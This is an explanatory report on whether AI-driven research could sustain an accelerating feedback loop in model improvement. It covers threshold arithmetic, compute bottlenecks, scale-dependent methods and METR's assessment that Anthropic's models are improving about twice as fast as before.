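For the feedback to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the next model's score. If each point raises research effort by 15%, that model raises it by about 1%, which raises efficiency by about another 1%, matching the first gain. At 10% per point, the second gain is only about 0.65%, and at 20% it is about 1.3%.

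Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising.

The threshold moves a good deal with the return to research:

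| Yearly growth in efficiency, if effort triples | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.5 | 31% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 9-fold | 2 | 8% |

All three rows are within the range of published estimates of efficiency growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten, so the 15% threshold is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. In a note for METR, two of the economists who built the model call their choice of values "very loose" and a first draft.

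### Why faster staff are not enough

Research effort includes experiments as well as people's work, so when a lab's staff become twice as productive, its research effort less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight in research effort is also a third, doubling staff productivity raises effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%.

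Another way to estimate how research effort responds to capability is to start from the lab's agents. A lab can get more work from them by running more copies or by using a better model. Older estimates of this trade-off imply that one extra ECI point adds as much work as running 15% to 30% more copies. The total effect on research depends on how much of its research budget the lab spends on running agents, because a better model improves only that part.

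At the upper estimate of 30%, the lab would need to spend about half its research budget on agents to reach the threshold. At the lower estimate of 15%, it would fall slightly short even if it spent the whole budget on agents. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the trade-off figures are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and models. Outsiders don't know what share of their research budgets labs spend on agents, though it has probably grown. But the calculation shows why effort could respond more strongly to capability as labs automate more of their work, and why the 9% average may already be too low.

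### Whether agents can replace experiments

The response could also fall as a lab adds more and better agents, because they may have to wait for the same fixed supply of experiment compute. How soon this happens depends on whether labour can substitute for compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to infer whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements from how labs have responded to prices. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute. If labs then use over 10% more compute per employee, compute and labor are substitutes, and their elasticity of substitution is above one. If compute per employee rises by less than 10%, they are complements, and the elasticity is below one.

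If labour and compute are substitutes, plentiful agents can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments and running more of them on small models. If they are complements, fixed compute caps research effort however many agents the lab adds. An explosion would then require s to be above one, so that discoveries led to further discoveries fast enough without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

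Researchers analysed 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 in two ways. In one, they measured compute as raw computation. By that measure, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

But labs also need to test ideas at close to the size of their best models, which kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This time the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

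The data aren't good enough to show which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the labs, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a lab can run, which the second analysis depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a third looks far too low for that year. A wrong ratio would do little harm if it were equally wrong in every lab and year, but nobody has shown that it was. The first result is fragile too, because pricing compute differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements.

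Software progress could speed up a lot even if labour and compute are complements. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before the shortage of compute stopped any further gain. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a ceiling of only twofold. The ceiling is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

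Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better evidence will have to come from trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute a lab's research teams get, then comparing what the teams achieve. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

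Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this, and a bottleneck could still appear at five times the present pace.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The 15% threshold also depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. Research on the history of language models gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

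Earlier research estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer from an older design called an LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

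An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In a comparison across model sizes, it needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023, using the 2020 Transformer recipe, gives a 352-fold advantage.

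A second change also mattered more at large scale. In 2022 researchers found that labs should spend more of their compute on training text and less on making the network larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this brought a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Together the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For much smaller models, all progress over the period may have amounted to only about a 20-fold gain.

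These are long extrapolations, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on better training data, and they left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says reinforcement learning probably also works better at large scale. It rewards a model's successful attempts, and a small model may succeed too rarely to learn from them. But nobody has tested this cleanly.

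Scale-dependent methods could weaken the feedback at two points. One is how much capability rises when efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab buys more chips, so agents could make discoveries that their lab has too little compute to use.

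The other is the return to research, which is lower if some of the past growth in efficiency came from using known methods at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If that is the right figure for a lab with fixed compute, and research effort tripled each year, the return to research is about 0.37 and the threshold rises to 42% per ECI point.

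The measured growth rate of efficiency even depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that share one modern design but use more training compute every year. Compared with an LSTM, the models seem to become 63% more efficient each year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison their efficiency doesn't grow.

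Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, Forethought calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if compute had stayed fixed. This is a reason to expect slower progress if automated research has a fixed supply of chips. But larger computers may also make new kinds of improvement possible, in which case progress could be faster than the past trend suggests.

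Labs may also have found methods that work well at large scale because they were looking for such methods. A lab that expects ten times as many chips next year has little reason to perfect small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that agents with fixed compute could look for methods that use it better, as university researchers already do.

### Growth spurts

In a growth spurt, AI improves only one of the processes that training needs. The strength of the feedback can start above one, the level it needs to sustain itself, and later fall below it. As AI agents improve their process, its share of the total compute shrinks, which makes further improvements to it less valuable.

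Suppose a lab needs 100 units of compute to train a model, 50 for each of two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. Suppose also that the feedback through that process starts at three times the strength it needs to sustain itself. When agents cut the process from 50 units to 10, its share of the total falls from half to one-sixth, so another 1% improvement in it helps the model a third as much as before. The feedback is now only just strong enough to sustain itself. The agents' progress therefore stops accelerating while training still needs 60 units, even if they never run out of ideas for improving that process.

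Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test properly. A lab's progress might then come in bursts, even with agents working continuously. A new burst could begin if agents learned to improve the process that had been holding the lab back.

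Cheaper inference could strengthen the feedback in another way. If agents find a way to run a model on half the chips, the lab can run twice as many agents, which can also work on training methods. This adds a second feedback loop, and the combined strength of the two loops can exceed one even when neither does alone. Higher revenue that pays for more chips would add a third loop.

METR's evidence suggests that the inference loop is weak for now. In a test published in July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found savings cheaply at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further improvement. People made slower progress at first, spending about $2,500 for each 1% saved, but their returns fell much less as spending rose. If extra agents mostly repeat one another's discoveries, running them cheaply does little for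 research.

### From one development cycle to the next

The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes explicit the delay between improving a model and using the improvement in research. It asks whether a small extra gain in one development cycle leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next. The answer is a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

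reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is the boost a more capable model could give research, χ is the share of that boost that remains after testing and integration, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose a new model could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit remains, and the advance makes further progress 5% harder. The reproduction number is 0.6 × 10 / 5, or 1.2, so extra gains grow from one cycle to the next. If only 40% of the benefit remained, the number would be 0.8 and the extra gains would shrink.

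The threshold of one has the same meaning as in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, and in both models the result depends on AI's help relative to the rising difficulty of research. Including χ shows that the lab's organisation matters. χ can be high in a lab that still involves many people if it tests and adopts its agents' ideas efficiently, and low in a fully automated lab if most of its agents' ideas fail their tests.

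Improvements can also pass between labs through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Suppose each gain at either of two labs produces 0.7 of a further gain at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Neither lab reaches one further gain per gain by itself, but across both labs each gain produces 1.1 gains in the next cycle. Measuring feedback inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

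The length of the cycle, from one improvement to its use in further research, limits how fast gains can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.2, an extra gain can grow at most 1.44-fold in a year if the cycle takes six months, or almost ninefold if it takes one month. More staff and chips can bring a lab closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it. The cycle can be much shorter than the time between public releases.

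Forethought reaches the related conclusion that capabilities can approach infinity at a definite date only if the time needed to complete each loop shrinks towards zero. For the lab with a total elasticity of 1.5, the eleventh doubling would have to take about a week. If the lab still needed a month to test its discoveries and put them into a new model, the acceleration would have to slow before that doubling.

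The reproduction number can also pass one before anyone notices. At 1.02, with a six-month cycle, an extra gain grows by only about 4% a year, which would be hard to detect in benchmark scores. A lab with a reproduction number of 0.8 could be improving much faster because it was buying more chips, but its progress would fade if it stopped buying them.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* illustrates this with simulations whose settings are chosen to show the range of possibilities, not to forecast dates. Without feedback, the simulated field takes 24 years to reach a milestone that stands for human-level AI. With feedback but a reproduction number that always stays below one, it takes about 21 years. In another run, the reproduction number rises slightly above one and falls back well before the milestone. The field still reaches the milestone in about 13 years, so even a brief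 period above one can have a large effect.

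## How much faster the labs are improving their models

Outsiders can't observe the strength of the feedback inside a lab, but they can ask whether its models are improving faster than before and how much of the extra speed comes from AI. The most detailed attempt to answer these questions so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is now the main reason.

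### What METR could examine

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

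The data included models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated each of these from the day most employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

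### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| What METR estimated | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 and 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
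| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Doubling the yearly gain in points on such an index squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. With the slope of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use for the public index, a gain of 15 points a year means that effective compute grows about tenfold, and a gain of 30 points means that it grows about a hundredfold. AECI may have a different slope, but the squaring would still apply.

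The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty in METR's assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a small acceleration. METR's overall judgement of about two also draws on evidence it was not allowed to publish, and some team members did not share that judgement.

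METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or rival labs may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison among Anthropic's own models is the better guide. Even 1.4 is higher than the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for this year.

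All these figures come from well-specified tasks that a computer or an answer key can grade. METR is unsure how such scores relate to broader ability. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because the newest models already solve most of the problems and the few that remain are a poor measure of how far a model has advanced.

Released models can be tested despite the labs' secrecy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is very fast, but a constant doubling time corresponds roughly to a straight line on the capability index, so only a shortening doubling time would show acceleration.

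### A single jump or a new pace

Suppose a lab's score normally rises by 15 points a year. One year, the lab also introduces a much larger model that adds another 15 points at once. The score rises by 30 points that year, twice the usual amount, but the underlying pace has not changed, so the next year's gain will be 15 again.

Anthropic's public models fit this account fairly well. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new and more capable family than the earlier Opus models, so the improvement could have been a one-time jump. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out because they keep improving quickly after Mythos. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

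The data also fit a combination of a jump and a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart this way, with the jump at Mythos. The pace after the jump is then 1.63 times the earlier pace, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later to allow for the time researchers need to make use of a better model. dprkay guesses that the pace has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026. If so, the doubling is too recent for anyone to say how long it will last.

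METR notes that Anthropic improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could also make an ordinary year afterwards look fast. But a rough check suggests that the earlier pace wasn't very slow. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. On the public index, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the two indices have similar scales, Anthropic had been improving about as fast as the public frontier.

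Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. A lab that has always trained its models on tasks resembling the benchmarks would have inflated scores, but not necessarily a faster rate of improvement. Tuning would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025 than before. METR's comparison suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less than other labs do, but it can't show whether Anthropic's habits changed. Models can also influence benchmarks, since people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

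Changes in training sped up progress even before agents did much of the labs' research. Epoch AI compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained in a new way to work through a problem at length before answering. Better training data or more reinforcement learning could have helped Anthropic in the same way. But a lab can't keep raising the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and one that has gone from 20% to 80% has already had most of the benefit.

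Gains from better data may also be partly gains from automated research, because some lab staff already have agents build the environments on which the next model trains. METR's published figures don't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and data each contributed to the acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, then without AI's help it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

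METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has been adding training compute for years, but steady growth adds about the same number of points each year, so compute could raise the pace only by growing faster than before. Suppose training compute used to grow threefold a year and effective compute tenfold. To double the pace through training compute alone, Anthropic would have had to increase it about 30-fold a year, which would be hard to miss in the internal data METR reviewed.

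Better methods must then account for most of the speedup. Because they are only one part of progress, the rate of finding them must have risen by more than the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would have to be finding them about two and a half to three times as fast as before.

AI is only one possible reason for the speedup. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed the description of it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

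METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI is now the main reason it continues. AI contributes mainly by helping people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR's claim about training compute leaves out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

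(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes a lab's labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, the formula gives 2.1 times as much software progress. If the lab also quadruples its research compute, the formula gives four times as much progress. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Some of the growth in labour comes from hiring, so AI's share is less than 55%. Tadepalli concludes that AI directly accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

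AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra chips, if the lab bought them because AI had made them more useful. Counting that credit would be reasonable in a history of the past year, but it matters less for predicting the next few years, because an acceleration that depends on buying chips faster is not self-sustaining. Anthropic would then be more like Lab C, whose progress sped up only while investors kept paying for hardware.

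### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and say where it mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can debate the slope of the benchmark chart, but they can't check the reasoning that led METR to attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI. Seeing the evidence would not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

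Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but its independence from Anthropic was limited. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Most readers therefore have to take the attribution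 to AI on trust, though none of this suggests that METR's estimate is wrong.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, acceleration counts as dramatic if observed or expected progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic, METR and Cotra have disagreed about whether and when the company crossed this threshold.

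In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

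In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before, according to Benzinga (2026), because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities. But Brinsa writes that in the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

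METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further on 6 November and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had seen only the public version.

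On 9 November, in the safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors in a second amendment to its prospectus that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The first is about one model, while Anthropic based the second on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

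Anthropic now agrees that it has crossed the threshold, and the remaining dispute is whether it had already done so on observed progress alone, perhaps as early as July. METR's estimate that the pace of improvement has about doubled can't quite settle this, because METR compared it with Anthropic's typical pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. Suppose the typical pace was 15 points a year, the fastest sustained pace was 18, and the company now gains 30. Its pace is then double the typical one but only two-thirds higher than the fastest. But AI may already have been helping by 2025, in which case METR's baseline is too high and the pace has more than doubled since before AI helped.

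Some people also suspect Anthropic's motives. Tom's Hardware noted in June that the company's published figures on its use of AI were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after it first filed to go public. A company whose business plan depends on automated research has an interest in telling investors that the automation is working.

This is a good reason to discount Anthropic's own figures, but it explains less about METR's. METR took no money from the company and had access to data that Anthropic did not prepare for investors. The August report is also evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic would hardly have told the public "not yet" while privately considering a factor of two plausible if it had mainly wanted to impress the market. It may also have wanted to look safe to everyone else, which could conflict with looking fast to investors.

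### Activity at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about what its researchers do than about how fast its models improve. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for less than one workday for every workday of human labour, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1.

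The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The use of agents increased over the same period, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI system judged the results, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, leaving out those with undetermined outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths. But people stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the success rate for those tasks doesn't show how often agents succeed alone.

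In November, OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate is hard to compare over time. If they give better agents harder work, the rate can stay flat while the agents improve. It can also rise because researchers have learned which tasks not to delegate.

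More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose a lab used to test its ten most promising ideas each month, and three of them worked. With agents it can test 30, but the extra 20 are ideas it would once have skipped, and only two of those work. Tripling the number of experiments has raised the number of useful discoveries from three to five. The lab then has to combine them in one model, where some may interfere with others, and wait for a training run large enough to benefit from them. OpenAI likewise does not expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with its own figures.

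Even chip use can be a poor measure of a lab's progress, because the total can stay nearly flat while work on its most important model falls sharply. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra, its flagship model line, to more secure research environments after finding early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. That offset about 85% of the drop, so total chip use for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

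The amount of code written is an even looser measure. Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls in October, its staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR estimated that the models they were building were improving only about twice as fast.

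## How much each new model adds to research productivity

Anthropic's researchers could be working 12 times as fast while their models improve only twice as fast, because the gain gets smaller at each step between the two. Agents speed up particular tasks, such as writing code, but help less with the rest of a researcher's job, so total output rises by less. The lab's research effort rises by less still, because it also depends on chips for experiments. Research effort improves the lab's methods, but how fast models improve also depends on growth in training compute.

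### From faster coding to better models

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, works through most of these steps, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff each produce eight times as much code as before. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output equals

(code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output. Kwa weights researchers' work at 0.55 and compute at 0.45 in the lab's research effort. If compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

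Suppose a lab's effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, with threefold growth from more training compute and 3.3-fold from better methods. If the lab starts finding better methods 1.8 times as fast, they contribute between eight- and ninefold a year, and effective compute grows about 26-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.4 times the previous growth rate.

| Quantity | Gain |
|---|---|
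| Speed on one task (coding) | 8 |
| A researcher's total output | 2.8 |
| The lab's research effort | 1.8 |
| Pace of capability | 1.4 |

The last figure is close to Anthropic's own estimate. According to Mowshowitz, the company's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in late September.

The way Kwa combines code with other work has surprisingly little effect on the estimated gain in total output. If extra code is worth little without extra thinking and planning, researchers will spend less of their day coding, so code output can rise eightfold only if agents make coding about 23 times as fast. The time this frees raises total output 2.75-fold. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all day coding, so the same eightfold rise requires agents to make coding only about four times as fast, and total output rises about threefold.

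It matters more whether the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is also 1.8 times as long for the same task, the eightfold rise amounts to a 4.4-fold rise, and a researcher's output has only about doubled. People also have agents write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool Kwa describes from METR that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

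Agents also produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees spend some of the time the agents save on building tools to keep track of them.

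### Working back from a doubled pace

Cotra calculates in the other direction, asking how much AI must have raised the value of researchers' labour if it has doubled the pace of capability progress at Anthropic.

The first step is to convert faster capability growth into faster discovery of methods. For the invented lab to double its pace, effective compute has to grow 100-fold a year. Training compute still supplies a factor of three, so methods have to supply a factor of 33, and the lab has to find them about 2.9 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it comes from AI. This step assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, which fits the internal data METR reviewed.

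The second step goes from methods to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate at which a lab finds better methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, because the whole speedup has to come from labour.

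The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the necessary gain in labour has risen to about tenfold. The correction would be smaller if the pace doubled only recently.

A tenfold productivity gain in this sense speeds up research more than having ten times the staff would. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, because they have to coordinate and some tasks have to wait for others. Cotra compares the gain to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

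The result depends heavily on the second step:

| Assumption about the second step | Labour gain needed, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|
| Labour and compute matter equally (Cotra) | 4 to 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 to 7 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 8 to 27 |
| Equal weights, but experiment compute is also double its old trend | 2 to 4.5 |

The last row matters because a lab with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more chips, as Tadepalli argues Anthropic has done. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration also lowers the answer. If AI raised the pace only from 1.2 to 2 times its old level, the invented lab must find methods about 2.1 times as fast as it would without AI, which takes about 4.4 times as much labour.

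Cotra finds that the estimate of 10 agrees "surprisingly well" with the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. But reasonable assumptions can produce estimates anywhere from 2 to 27, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either the estimate or the staff's figure.

### What trials and surveys have found

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. AI made them about 20% slower on average, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The models they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is now a historical result. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

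By early 2026, many developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a reliable version of the same trial. Developers can also distort such a trial by holding back tasks they would hate to do without AI, which leaves out the work where AI helps most. In a February update, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay.

Technical workers surveyed by METR put the productivity gain from the AI tools of early 2026 at 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded code that nobody would otherwise have written. It still expected the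 true gain to be somewhat lower.

In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its overly coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how poorly people judge the kinds of things the survey asked about. When summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR reports that in a separate Anthropic survey about Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. With so few respondents, one different answer would have changed the share by almost six percentage points.

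Anthropic's eightfold figure for code comes from the second quarter of 2026. In October, its staff informally estimated a twelvefold gain. A gain that large is especially hard to judge because few people still do the work without AI. Someone who last wrote code by hand a year ago has to guess how long today's project would have taken without AI.

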